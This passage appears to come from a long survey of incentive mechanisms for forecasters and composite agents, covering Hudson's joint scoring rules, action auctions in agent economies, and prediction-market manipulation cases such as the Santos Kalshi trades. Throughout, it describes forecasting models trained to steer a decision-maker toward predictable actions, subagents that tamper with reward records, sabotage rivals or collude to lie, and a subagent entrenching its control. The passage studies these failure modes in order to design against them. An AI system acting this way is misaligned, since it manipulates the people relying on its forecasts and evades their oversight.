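The unit could instead ask for two conditional forecasts, one for each treatment. An honest forecaster reports a 90% risk of death without extra care and a 20% risk with it. The unit then gives extra care, and the forecaster expects a score of −0.50. If the forecaster falsely reports a 95% risk with extra care, the unit withholds it, and the patients again get the worse treatment. The unit then scores only the honest 90% forecast, and the forecaster's expected score rises to −0.33 because outcomes are easier to predict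 at a 90% risk than at a 20% risk.

### Paying for the difference between scores

Hudson's rule pays each forecaster its own score minus the average score of its rivals. With n forecasters, and a as the action taken, forecaster i receives

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, a) − [sum over j ≠ i of s(pⱼ, a)] ÷ (n − 1)

Here s(pᵢ, a) is the score that i's forecast for action a would earn on its own, under any strictly proper scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike. The payments always sum to zero.

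A forecaster can't change its rivals' forecasts, so its best report is still the truth, whichever action the unit takes. But it no longer gains from a predictable result. If two forecasters are both honest, each scores −0.50 with extra care and −0.33 without it, so the difference between their scores is zero either way. A reader of *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, Hudson's longer account of the work, asked whether competing forecasters would try to make the world less predictable. Hudson replied that this would hurt them all equally, so the effect would cancel out too.

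If both forecasters tell the lie about extra care, they tie, but either could do better by reporting the true 20%. If the unit believes the more hopeful forecast for each treatment, it gives extra care, and the honest forecaster expects to beat the other by 1.91.

| Forecast with extra care | Expected score as the only forecaster | Expected payment against an honest rival |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (honest) | −0.50 | 0 |
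| 95% (false) | −0.33 | −1.91 |

### Why the best action wins

The main theorem in *Joint Scoring Rules* concerns two or more forecasters who all know the true probabilities. The decision-maker judges each action by the most favourable forecast anyone gives for it, and takes the action that looks best. An equilibrium is a set of reports in which no forecaster could do better by changing only its own. By the theorem, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action it would choose if it knew the true probabilities, and the forecasts it receives for that action are honest.

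The proof first shows that a forecaster that reports honestly on every action never expects a negative payment, because no rival can expect a higher score than an honest report gets. Since the payments sum to zero, every forecaster must expect exactly zero in equilibrium.

Suppose a forecaster oversells an action, making it look better than the best action really is. The decision-maker will then take an oversold action. Another forecaster can report the truth about that action without changing the choice, because the decision-maker uses only the most favourable forecast. That other forecaster would expect to earn more than zero, so this is not an equilibrium.

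Suppose instead that a forecaster understates how good the best action is. If a rival reports the truth about it, the decision-maker takes it, since nothing else looks better. The rival then beats the forecaster who understated it, which again rules out an equilibrium. So in any equilibrium, everyone tells the truth about the best action and the decision-maker takes it.

Hudson also proves that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only rules of this zero-sum form can achieve the result, so a designer shouldn't expect to get it by accident.

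Always believing the most favourable forecast may be hard in practice, because it means ignoring half of the evidence when two forecasters disagree. Averaging also works if there are two forecasters and the decision-maker maximises expected utility. With three or more, all the others may undersell an action so badly that one honest forecaster can't raise the average enough. The 2024 version of *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes either letting the forecasters form coalitions to correct the average together, or having the decision-maker occasionally leave a randomly chosen forecaster out of the average. A simpler rule is to pick one forecaster at random and take the action its forecasts favour.

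All of this assumes that the list of actions is detailed enough. If a diner asks only about restaurants, a forecaster can still influence which dish the diner orders. Listing every dish in every restaurant prevents this but makes the list very long. Hudson proposes splitting the list in half, asking what would follow from continuing the search in each half, and keeping the better half. Ten such comparisons are enough for about a thousand actions. Even one can be enough if a forecaster first predicts which action will win and that action is then compared with all the rest together.

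### Forecasts for actions that nobody takes

The theorem guarantees honest forecasts only for the action taken. A forecaster has no reason to lie about the other actions, but little reason to forecast them carefully.

Rivals do punish extreme errors. Suppose the best action succeeds 80% of the time and a second action 50% of the time. If B says that the second action succeeds only 1% of the time, A can get the agent to try it by claiming 81%. A's forecast is also wrong but much closer to the truth, so A expects to beat B by about 1.37 under the logarithmic rule. If B had said 30%, A would gain nothing this way, because 81% is further from 50% than 30% is. So any forecast between 20% and 80% for the second action can survive indefinitely.

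Under a stricter decision rule, the agent takes an action that the forecasters disagree about whenever there is one. The only equilibrium is then for forecasters to be honest about every action, but this result depends on everyone knowing the exact probabilities. If anyone's report contains even the slightest error, the agent picks its actions without regard to how good they are.

Randomising some of the agent's choices is a more practical remedy. Chen and colleagues needed every action to have some chance of being taken, including disastrous ones. With Hudson's payments, the agent can randomise only among actions it would accept if it knew the truth, and it still gets honest forecasts for all of them. If the forecasters made an acceptable action look worse than it is to keep it out of the draw, one of them could report the truth, bring the action back in and beat the others whenever the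 agent drew it. This seems a real improvement on giving every action a chance, though it also relies on the forecasters having the same knowledge.

### Training a forecaster against itself

Hudson tested the rule in a small simulated environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with randomly generated preferences usually took the action that the forecasts favoured, but gave the others some chance. The forecasting models learned by small adjustments that improved their scores, and these adjustments took account of how a forecast changed the decision. The training therefore rewarded manipulation directly. (Whether learners discover steering without such help is a separate question.)

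One group of models was trained without any protection. A second group was trained with Hudson's payments, and each model competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In a third group, each model used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to produce two slightly different forecasts that competed against each other.

The unprotected models became the most accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took, because they steered it towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and from that point the decision-maker's utility stopped improving. Under both versions of Hudson's payments, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's utility kept rising. The differences from the unprotected models were statistically significant.

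Steering got worse as training went on. If a model was badly wrong about an action, it gained by making the action look unattractive. Correcting its forecast made it lose if the correction also made the decision-maker more likely to take the action.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate and compared three ways of undoing it. The first was to train the models without rewarding them for their effect on the decision, much as if they were learning from historical data. The second, competition against an identical copy, worked about as well, which makes sense because two identical forecasts always tie, whichever action the decision-maker takes. The third, competition between the two dropout forecasts, reduced manipulation faster and further and gave the decision-maker more utility, but only its advantage over the first method was statistically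 significant.

The 2024 version of *Joint Scoring Rules* tentatively attributes the dropout forecasts' better performance to the wider range of actions they led the decision-maker to try. The published version suggests instead that when two forecasts for an action differ, the more accurate one gains if the decision-maker takes that action. If so, a small difference in knowledge created an incentive to steer, which happened to be useful here because it brought neglected actions back into consideration.

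The results changed little when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used a different scoring rule, restricted the decision-maker to the better half of the actions, added more forecasters, or trained the models on historical data first. But the environment is tiny, and Hudson gives the theory more weight than the experiments.

### Internal bets already work this way

When two Kelly bettors, A and B, bet on what the agent sees, A's log odds against B change each round by the difference between their logarithmic scores. That difference equals Hudson's payment to A under the logarithmic rule. With more subagents, the payment equals the change in A's log odds against each rival, averaged over the rivals. A composite agent whose subagents bet against each other therefore already uses a joint scoring rule. If A and B know the same things and forecast honestly, their forecasts match and their weights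 don't change, so neither gains by steering the agent.

The problem with internal betting may be its decision rule. In the earlier blocking bet, A used its weight of 0.55 to hold the average estimate for going right at 4.50 dollars, so the agent went left for 5 dollars. If the agent had believed the more favourable forecast, it would have gone right and ruined A, regardless of A's weight.

Even under averaging, B can counter A by betting that going left pays nothing, which lowers the estimate for left to 0.55 × 5 = 2.75 dollars. The agent then goes right, A loses everything, and the market refunds B's false bet. This works as long as A has less than two-thirds of the weight. However, A used the same trick, so a subagent that is wrong about what going right pays can use it too.

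If a composite agent believes the most favourable forecast, a subagent with only 1% of the weight can mislead it. That subagent could promise that some third option pays a thousand dollars, and the agent would try it. The subagent would lose its 1%, but trying the option once might be enough to give the subagent what it wanted, if it valued the option for its own sake, or to cause harm, if the option was dangerous.

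The larger difficulty is unequal knowledge. *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* gives the case of a rival that knows nothing and assigns every outcome the same probability. The rival's score is the same for every action, so subtracting it from the other forecaster's score leaves that forecaster with its original incentive to favor actions with predictable results.

Suppose one action succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%, B forecasts 50% for both, and the agent averages A's and B's forecasts to choose between them. If A is honest, the agent takes the first action and A gains nothing over B. If A claims that the first action succeeds only 20% of the time, that action's average falls to 35%, below the second action's 37.5%. The agent then takes the worse action, and A expects to gain 0.13 over B. The stacked deck is a more extreme case of this.

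Hudson spent much of the project looking for a rule that would work when forecasters have private information, and now doubts that one exists. One obstacle is that the agent's choice reveals some of what the other forecasters know, so each forecaster wants to report what would follow from an action given that the agent chose it. Dynomight found the same distortion in conditional prices. Hudson conjectures that forecasters who repeatedly announced their predictions in public would come to agree, but hasn't ruled out that they would mislead each other early on to profit later.

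He also suggests that steering might not be worthwhile for equally capable models, because they might find it too hard to guess where they have an advantage, though he wouldn't rely on this with very powerful models. On the project's Manifund funding page, *Avoiding incentives for performative prediction in AI*, he reports that private information made no difference in the toy environment. The paper uses dropout to create differences in information, which is a mild test because dropout varies at random and gives neither forecaster a lasting advantage to exploit.

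### Giving each trader a twin

If the rule works because rivals have equal knowledge, a designer could create such rivals by copying subagents. A reader of *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* raised this possibility for logical inductors, the market-based reasoners in Garrabrant's example. The designer would duplicate each trader and make each pair's earnings sum to zero. Participants in the discussion concluded that this might work against blocking bets with only minor changes to the formalism, but nobody offered a proof.

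The reader pointed out that a logical inductor is already zero-sum as a whole, because its traders compete for a fixed amount of wealth. But the traders know different things, so the richest trader with a particular piece of knowledge can still profit by steering towards actions where that knowledge helps it win bets. A rival with the same knowledge would remove this profit, but it wouldn't determine the prices of untried actions. Those prices would be left over from a time when the market was less sure what the agent would do. The reader expected them to be fairly reasonable, but nothing guarantees this.

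A more basic problem is that if each pair's earnings sum to zero, no pair can gain weight from another. Suppose the designer splits A into twins with weights of 0.275 each, and B into twins with 0.225 each. When the agent visits the card table, both A twins name the right colour and tie, so the pair's weight stays at 0.55. The pair gains nothing from stacking the deck or from knowing more about the world. If the designer lets the pairs bet against each other as well, greater knowledge earns weight again, but so does stacking the deck, because both A twins profit at B's expense. A designer could allow bets between pairs only on events like rain, which no subagent controls, but skill at forecasting rain may be a poor guide to skill at forecasting the results of the agent's actions.

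The twins must also keep the same knowledge. If one A twin secretly stacks the deck, it will beat the other just as A beat B. Another reader described a forecaster who bribes the favourite in an election to drop out and bets on the opponent. Hudson agreed that forecasters have this incentive if they can influence the world other than through their predictions, but replied that a predictive model can by default only predict. That is a fair defence of his own proposal, but the subagents of a composite agent can do more than predict.

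Copying creates another problem if each twin knows that the other will reason as it does. Hudson's argument requires each twin to follow causal decision theory, which judges a choice only by what it causes, and so to treat the other's forecast as fixed. A twin that expects its copy to match whatever report it makes will expect a tie from any report, true or false. According to Hudson, ensuring that models reason causally, and keep doing so, is an unsolved problem.

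Colluding twins can't both raise their payments, since these sum to zero, so they need some other reason to lie, such as a stake in the outcome. Suppose a forecaster in the intensive care unit wants the unit to withhold extra care. Against an honest rival, it has to claim that fewer than 20% of patients die without extra care. Claiming that extra care is deadly wouldn't work, because the unit believes whichever forecast is more hopeful. If the forecaster says 19%, it expects to lose about 1.19 to its rival, so it will lie only if it values the result more than that.

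Two forecasters that both want to withhold care can agree to say that extra care kills 95% of patients, and neither loses anything by lying. One of them could still gain 1.91 if it told the truth while the other lied. But twin forecasters that expect to act alike can't expect that gain, so even a slight preference for withholding care is enough to make them lie. A designer who copies a trader to give it an equally informed rival will normally copy its preferences too.

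## The view that subagents should pay for control

Most of the remedies so far let subagents gain influence by forecasting accurately, then try to stop them from abusing it. An action auction no longer grants influence for forecasts, and instead has subagents bid for the right to choose the agent's next action. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward that follows. It profits only if the action turns out to be worth more than the bid, so it does not profit from predicting its own behaviour.

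### How the auction works

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, give this idea an exact form. Their agent makes one decision after another and observes only the reward of the option it takes. Its subagents, which they call hypotheses, are computer programs. In each round, every subagent recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. It then bids the amount it promised, or all the money it has if that is less. Nobody sees anyone else's bid, and the winner pays exactly what it bid (a first-price sealed-bid auction). The agent takes the option the winner recommended and adopts the winning bid as its own estimate of the reward. Afterwards,

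winner's new wealth = old wealth − bid + reward + allowance

The losers pay nothing and receive only their allowance, which is a small handout of new money.

Suppose A has 55 dollars and B has 45, no action can earn more than 10, and going left earns 5. Leaving the allowance aside, if A promises 5 for going left, it still has 55 dollars afterward, however confidently it predicted that the agent would go left. If it promises 8, it loses 3. If it promises 4, it gains 1, but B can then offer 4.50 for the same action and take the profit. Five rounds of going left under the auction, with A promising 5 each time, therefore leave A's weight at 0.55, whereas they raised it to 0.997 when the subagents bet on the agent's actions.

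Trips to the card table now cost A money. Suppose the table earns the agent nothing and B offers 10 dollars to go and look at the clock. A has to bid slightly more than 10 dollars for each trip and gets nothing back, even if it names every card correctly, because the auction doesn't pay for correct predictions. After five trips, A has less than 5 dollars left and can't outbid B again.

An agent that skips the promises and follows whichever subagent has the best average reward can end up following worse advice, as Oesterheld and colleagues show. Suppose that in each round the agent picks one of the available numbers between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its reward. One subagent always recommends the largest number. Another recommends the smallest number above one half, if there is one, and otherwise the largest. If the agent mostly tests the first subagent when all the numbers are small,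 and the second when some are large, the second will have the better average despite giving worse advice. Promises correct for this because the first subagent can promise little when the numbers are small and still keep its word.

### What the allowance guarantees

Each subagent's total allowance must grow without limit, but the amount handed out per round, averaged over all rounds so far, must shrink towards zero. In one example from Oesterheld and colleagues, subagent number i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n, where 1 is the largest possible reward. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, so even a subagent far down the list eventually receives as much as it needs.

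This lets a poor subagent test an option that a rich one has kept untried. Suppose going left pays $5 and going right pays $10. A is rich and keeps sending the agent left at an honest price of $5. B knows that right pays $10 but has no money. If B is second on the list and $10 is the largest possible reward, B's allowance is $2.50 in the first round, then $1.25, $0.83 and $0.63. In the fifth round, it bids the $5.21 it has saved. The agent goes right and earns $10, and B ends the round with $10.50, including its new allowance. From then on, B can bid the full $10.

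A can't answer with a blocking bet, because the auction doesn't accept bets against an option. A can only promise more for going left, and it has to pay what it promises. B can bid 10 after 31 rounds if it keeps saving, and from then on A loses about 5 dollars every time A wins. Even with 1,000 dollars to spend, A could keep this up for only a little over 200 rounds in all.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the auction meets a general criterion of rationality with two parts. First, the agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a subagent keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing its advice, and the rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit. So the agent may keep ignoring an attractive promise only if it has good evidence that the subagent breaks its promises.

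The proof tracks each subagent's wealth, which can't fall below zero. The winners together therefore can't overpay by more than the total allowance, which becomes negligible per round. A subagent that promises more than the winning bid and still loses must have been too poor to bid what it promised. But the allowance it has received grows without limit, so it must have lost that money on promises it didn't keep.

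It follows that if a subagent can always find an option that pays at least a certain amount, the agent will average at least that amount in the long run. The result extends to gambles. Suppose the agent must repeatedly choose between a known sum and a bet that pays 1 if some remote binary digit of π is 1. If it can't predict these digits better than chance, it learns to take the bet when the sum is below one half and to take the sum when it is above one half. It doesn't need to choose at random to learn this, because it tests an option when some subagent can afford the test. Oesterheld and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a theory of rational choice shouldn't have to assume that the agent can make choices nobody else can predict. But a subagent can also spend its allowance on testing a terrible idea.

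The guarantee applies in the long run, which can take a very long time to reach. With the allowance above, the tenth subagent on the list would need about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to save half of the largest possible reward. An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) also meets both conditions and would reduce this to about 660 rounds. But the larger allowance would also fund more false promises. After 660 rounds, the proven limit on the agent's average overestimation would be about 0.12, compared with 0.02 under the smaller allowance.

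### Advisers who own shares

The same principle applies to paying an outside adviser. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* considers a firm that asks an expert which action to take and always follows the advice. Paying for accuracy would give the expert the same reason to favour predictable actions as Othman and Sandholm's expert had. If the firm instead gives the expert a fixed share of the proceeds, he will recommend whatever he thinks will earn the most. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) likewise scores a recommendation by its value to the person who receives it.

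Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from some special cases, every payment rule that makes honest advice optimal amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the result. In one version, the price rises with each share, so that n shares cost n²/2 dollars in total. An expert who recommends going right, and expects it to pay 10 dollars per share, will buy 10 shares for 50 dollars and expect a profit of 50. If he recommended going left, which pays 5, he would buy 5 shares for 12.50 and expect a profit of 12.50. He therefore prefers to recommend the better action, and the number of shares he buys shows how much he expects it to pay.

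The firm can also expect to learn only the average payoff. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that no rule of this kind can make it strictly profitable for the expert to be honest about anything else, such as how much the payoff might vary or how likely a disaster is. Any extra payment for accuracy on those details would give the expert a reason to recommend actions with predictable results. A composite agent that pays only for results therefore gives up much of the information a prediction market would provide.

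A firm that consults several experts, each of whom might know something that changes the decision, must not let any of them profit from the project's failure. An auction inside a composite agent can break this rule. Suppose subagent A has a wealth of 55 and subagent B has 45. If B promises 8 and delivers 5, its wealth falls to 42. Nobody pays A anything, but A's share of the total wealth rises from 55% to about 57%, and B has less to bid with next time. A therefore has a reason to want B's action to go badly.

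### Economies that learned to solve puzzles

Programmers were building internal economies long before these proofs. In the 1980s, John Holland designed systems of simple rules that bid for the right to act, with each winner paying the rules that acted just before it. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) developed this approach into a system called the Hayek Machine. The winner of each auction buys control of the world from the previous winner. It then acts, keeps any reward, and sells control to the highest bidder in the next auction.

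The resale price lets the system account for delayed effects. Suppose going left earns 6 dollars now and leads to a position with no resale value, while going right earns 2 but leads to a position that the next winner will pay 8 for. A subagent that receives only the immediate reward would offer at most 6 for going left and 2 for going right, so the agent would go left. If the subagent can also sell the position, it can offer up to 10 for going right.

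Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, started with subagents made of random computer code. Rich subagents created mutated copies of themselves, gave them some starting money and usually took a tenth of their profits. The system removed any subagent whose wealth fell below its starting money. One task was to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving blocks between three other stacks, with no reward until the copy was finished. The economy learned to solve almost all random problems with stacks of 200 blocks. Competing methods solved stacks of eight blocks at most, and the neural network that did so worked on an easier version of the task and had a hand-coded count of the blocks already in place. The economy also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube.

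Baum and Durdanovic attribute this success to strict rules about property. Everything must have an owner, every trade must be voluntary, and trades must neither create nor destroy money. A rational newcomer can then profit only by increasing what the world pays the economy as a whole. In Holland's systems, by contrast, several rules could be active at once and share a reward, so a rule could profit just by being active when the reward arrived, even if it made things worse.

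When Baum and Durdanovic relaxed the rules, the subagents exploited every way of creating money and stopped solving the hard problems. In another test, the researchers chose the winner at random, with probabilities proportional to the bids, and the economy never got past six blocks. This second result is a warning for proposals that pick policies at random according to the money behind them, although those proposals also use different payments.

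In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) used an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. They proved a result that the earlier systems lacked: if every subagent bids the full long-run value of its action, none can gain by changing only its own bid, and the composite agent acts optimally.

There are also bad equilibria. Suppose winning is worth 1 to A and 2 to B. If A bids 100 and B bids nothing, A wins and pays the second-highest bid, which is zero, while B would have to pay 100 to win. Chang and colleagues therefore give every subagent at least one clone. If B's clone bids 2, A has to pay 2 for something worth 1. Clones make such bluffs harder to sustain but don't rule them out, because if all the others bid nothing, none of them gains by outbidding A. In the first-price auction of Oesterheld and colleagues, A would pay its own bid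 and lose 99.

Clones also keep trades from creating money. Without them, a seller could receive the highest bid while the buyer paid only the second-highest. In one experiment, the agent had to move right through a row of positions to reach a reward of 0.8. None of the versions without clones found the best route. Even with clones, when sellers could receive more than buyers paid, the subagent that moved left outbid the one that moved right. The version with clones that strictly conserved money learned fastest. In a harder task, an economy of this kind learned to rotate and shift distorted images of handwritten digits so that an existing classifier read about 93% of them correctly.

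These experiments provide good evidence that paying for control can coordinate many simple subagents. The evidence that it prevents steering is weaker, because the bidders competed only for money and couldn't change how the task was scored. Chang and colleagues also let subagents bid any amount, so their results don't show what happens when one bidder is much richer than the rest.

In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) use the term "deep market" for one in which the whole world is sold to one owner at a time. They propose a wide market, in which subagents buy and sell separate parts of the world and each can change only what it owns. This could limit the damage a single winner can do, but they leave open how to define property when subagents can't see the whole world. They think the most pressing need is for precise theoretical results, including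 the conditions under which such markets converge on good behaviour. Searching through large numbers of subagents is also less efficient than the usual way of training neural networks.

Language models may make the search easier, since they can supply subagents that are already competent. *Economy of Minds* (2026) rebuilds Baum's economy from copies of one language model, which differ in their prompts, bids and wealth. According to the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, the system's developers have tested groups of 10 to 17 agents, and one group's accuracy on a set of maths problems rose from 15.9% to 57%.

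### Harm that the winner doesn't pay for

An auction charges a subagent only for effects that the reward measures. If A's action earns 5 dollars and ruins something the reward doesn't measure, A pays nothing for that damage. Even measurable harm can exceed what the winner has at stake. If the lowest possible reward is zero, a subagent that promises 8 dollars can't lose more than 8, even if its action does 1,000 dollars of damage.

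A designer could lower the bottom of the scale to −1,000 and measure every bid from there. A subagent would then have to put up 1,005 dollars to promise a reward of 5, and would lose all of it in the worst case. But in the earlier example, B would need more than 1,005 dollars, instead of just over 5, to test the option on the right. Making subagents liable for disasters therefore makes it harder for poor ones to challenge rich ones.

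A subagent that can change the reward doesn't have to keep its promises. If A promises 10, delivers 5 and alters the record to show 10, it loses nothing. (In Ngo's model, a rich subagent can instead vote to reward something easy.) A can also sabotage its rivals. If A spoils whatever is on the right each time B wins the auction, B keeps promising 10 and receiving nothing, so it soon runs out of money.

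Even so, the agent satisfies the criterion of Oesterheld and colleagues, because B broke its promises whenever the agent tested it. One of their own test cases has the same structure. An offer pays 1 if the agent turns it down and nothing if the agent accepts it, so the agent is right to stop accepting. The agent can't tell from the rewards alone whether an option is bad in itself or somebody spoils it every time.

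Baum and Durdanovic would answer that only the current owner may act on the world, so A couldn't interfere during B's turn. This works well when a program can enforce the rule. But A could still set a trap during its own turn and then sell control to B. If B can't see the trap, it will pay as much as it would for an undamaged world. Bidders may learn to offer less after A has been in control, but by then A will already have profited. Delayed harm therefore lowers a subagent's resale price only if the next buyer can detect it.

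Oesterheld and colleagues' auction has no resale, because they want the agent to maximise its reward in the current round regardless of the effect on later rounds. They suggest that combinatorial auctions, in which bidders can bid on several things together, could account for effects across decisions.

### Buying control at a loss

Even when the reward is accurate, a subagent can knowingly pay for a bad action. If A is willing to lose 3 dollars each time it sends the agent left, 55 dollars will buy about 18 rounds. The auction limits such purchases but doesn't forbid them, and a subagent with a large fortune can make many.

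Resale can also help an owner stay in control. In Baum and Durdanovic's system, the owner can outbid everyone at no cost, because it pays the money to itself. They consider this a proper use of property rights, since nobody should be forced to sell. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest charging the owner a small rent to discourage holdouts. If the rent were 1% of its wealth per round, an owner with no other income would have about 37% of its money left after 100 rounds. But a good owner would have to pay it too.

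A subagent can also make itself hard to replace. Ngo doubted that a rich subagent could easily find rewards that only it could obtain, but getting in the others' way may be enough. Suppose A arranges things so that going right still earns 10 when A is in charge but only 2 when anyone else is. A can then win with a bid just above 2 and profit by nearly 8. If the card table is the only alternative, a trip there now costs A about 2 dollars, so one profitable round pays for almost four trips.

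In Ngo's action auction, traders can also buy control with money they earn by predicting observations. If A wins 10 dollars from its rivals each time it names a card, it can pay 10 dollars for every trip to the card table and never run out. These losses also leave its rivals with less money to bid against it.

The reader who questioned Ngo about easy rewards thought the only real solutions were to explore at random or to give money to other traders at random. Oesterheld and colleagues' allowance is a more systematic version of the second idea. But the allowance shrinks over time, while A can keep winning money from its bets on the cards until its rivals have none left.

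## The view that those who bet should be kept from the controls

An action auction still fails if a subagent can pay for control with its winnings from predictions. A designer could forbid subagents from betting on events they control, or allow these bets but limit what subagents can earn by causing an event. Exchanges that take bets from the public already face this choice.

### People who could cause what they bet on

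In February 2026, the former congressman George Santos bet on whether he would attend the State of the Union address, using Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade shares in future events. The law firm Akin Gump describes his trades in *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* (2026). Santos began buying "yes" shares on February 12. On February 22 he asked his followers on X which suit he should wear to the speech, the price rose, and he sold at a profit. The next day he posted a video insisting that he would attend, and about 40 minutes later he started buying "no" shares. On the day of the speech he posted that he was watching it from an airport, and he sold the "no" shares at a profit too.

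Kalshi's odds that Santos would attend had been close to 75%, according to CBS News' *George Santos agrees to $35,000 settlement in federal probe over Kalshi trades*. At those odds, a "no" share costs about 25 cents and pays a dollar, so he could quadruple his money by betting "no" and staying away. Kalshi reported Santos to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator. On July 31 he agreed to give up about $17,500 in profits, pay a $17,500 fine and stop trading on regulated exchanges for three years. He admitted no wrongdoing, and his lawyer said he had meant to attend until a winter storm disrupted his plans.

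This was the CFTC's first manipulation case in a prediction market. Foley & Lardner (2026), another law firm, quotes the regulator's description of a contract "whose underlying event" Santos "controlled". Akin Gump explains that insider-trading rules did not apply because the information he traded on was his own. The CFTC relied partly on his misleading posts, so it is less clear what would happen to someone who bet against their own attendance and then stayed at home without saying anything.

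The case of Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an Army special forces soldier, is mainly about inside knowledge. In April 2026, federal prosecutors charged him with using classified information to bet on Polymarket that Venezuela's president Nicolás Maduro would lose power and that American forces would enter the country. CryptoPotato's *US Soldier Charged With Using Classified Intel to Win $400K on Polymarket* reports that, according to the indictment, he staked about $33,000 and made about $410,000. He pleaded not guilty. CoinGeek's *Prediction markets under fire as insiders game the system* quotes the CFTC's allegation that he was "involved in the planning and execution" of Maduro's capture, so he may also have helped to cause it. But the operation would presumably have gone ahead without his bets, so he is more like a subagent that bets on what it already knows than one that acts to make its bet win.

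An article from the European Corporate Governance Institute argues for little or no regulation of informed trading as such, because a prediction market's main benefit to society is the information in its prices. That is a reasonable case for letting A bet on a card it has seen, but a poor one for letting A bet on a card it placed, since the bet then changes the event that the price was supposed to forecast. The law tends to draw the line at a duty to keep secrets, which is what the charges against Van Dyke depend on, as Popular Information's *Polymarket celebrates insider trading scandal* points out. Polymarket was also taking bets on when an online influencer would announce that his partner was pregnant, and he has no such duty about the timing.

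Some exchanges go further than the law and ban people from betting on events they can influence, even if they never use that influence. Kalshi suspended three political candidates for betting on their own elections. Two of them, who had each staked less than $100, accepted fines and five-year bans.

Without such a ban, there may be no price that is both accurate and harmless, as a reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten argued. Suppose an executive would lose 10,000 dollars by choosing a bad plan over a good one. She can buy up to 20,000 shares in either plan, and each share pays a dollar if she chooses that plan. If shares in the bad plan cost 10 cents, she can make 18,000 dollars on them by choosing it, which leaves her 8,000 ahead after the loss. Buying shares in the good plan at 90 cents and choosing it would earn her only 2,000. If shares in the bad plan cost 25 cents, she earns 5,000 either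 way. She makes more from the bad plan at any lower price, while at any higher price she always chooses the good plan and the market overstates the chance that she will choose the bad one.

A limit of 10,000 shares would solve this problem, because her winnings could then never exceed her loss from the bad plan. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models traders who bet and then vote on the outcome. Freeman and others later found that limits on betting budgets can make honest voting possible in such a setting, according to a summary in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023). But whoever sets the limit has to know roughly what each bettor would lose by causing the wrong outcome.

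### Limiting the return on a forced event

Demski's proposal limits the rate of return instead of the number of shares. In an ordinary market, someone who can force an event priced at 10 cents makes a 900% profit, while someone who can prevent it has to buy the opposite share for 90 cents and makes only 11%. If the event is an assassination, a would-be assassin can therefore earn a far higher return than a would-be bodyguard.

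Demski would make bettors lock up extra money, called a reserve, which they get back whatever happens. If a bettor thinks the event has a 20% chance, the 10-cent share is worth 20 cents to her, an expected return of 100%. If she must also lock up a 50-cent reserve, she puts up 60 cents and expects 70 back, so her expected return falls to about 17%.

One of his formulas sets the reserve at 1 − 2p when the price p is below 50 cents, and at zero otherwise. The total cost of a share in an unlikely event is then p + (1 − 2p) = 1 − p, the same as the cost of betting against it. Someone who can raise or lower the event's chance by a small amount x therefore expects the same return, x/(1 − p), either way. But forcing an event that has a 10% chance raises that chance by 90 points, while preventing it lowers the chance by only 10, so the assassin still does better.

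His other formula applies 1 − 2p at every price. Above 50 cents the reserve becomes negative, so the market lends the bettor part of the cost. A 90-cent share costs 10 cents up front. It pays 20 cents if the event happens and leaves the bettor owing 80 cents if it doesn't. Every share costs 1 − p up front and pays twice that if the event happens, so forcing an event earns a 100% return, however likely the event was.

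For an event with a price of 10 cents, the expected returns are:

| Rule | Forcing the event | Preventing it | Betting on it with an honest belief of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary market | 900% | 11% | 100% |
| 50-cent reserve on the event | 150% | 11% | 17% |
| Reserve below 50 cents only | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| Reserve below 50 cents, loan above | 100% | 100% | 11% |

As the last column shows, the remedy takes most of the reward away from people who correctly foresee surprises. Demski acknowledges this drawback and that his formulas still let people profit somewhat from causing events. The formulas also don't account for how difficult an event is to cause.

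Outside lenders could undo the reserve. A bettor who puts up 90 cents and is certain to get 80 back can borrow the 80 for a small fee, which restores her 900% return on the 10 cents she risks. Under the formula with loans, the market can use her reserve to fund the loan to the other side, and Demski expects this to make lenders more hesitant. But in this example the two sides together pay in a dollar, enough to return her 80 cents whichever side wins. If the other side can't repay its loan, she stands to lose only part of her winnings.

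Inside a composite agent, a cap of 100% slows steering but doesn't stop it. Suppose a subagent starts with 1% of the weight, can force an event every round, and always finds rivals to take the other side of its bet. It doubles its weight each round and has 64% after six rounds.

### Payments that don't reward sabotage

A market on whether a product will launch on time may reward employees for delaying the launch. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, looked for ways to pay forecasters that avoid this. In their model, forecasters care only about their pay and can influence the outcome after reporting. They call a mechanism principal-aligned if it gives forecasters no reason to act against the interests of the principal, who pays for the forecasts.

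The logarithmic rule fails this test because an employee who gives the launch a 20% chance scores −1.61 if it succeeds and −0.22 if it fails, so she gains by sabotaging it. Under the lopsided rule that kept Othman and Sandholm's expert honest, the same employee scores 2 × 0.2 − 0.2² = 0.36 if the launch succeeds and −0.2² = −0.04 if it fails. Her honest forecast is still her best report, and she now wants the launch to succeed.

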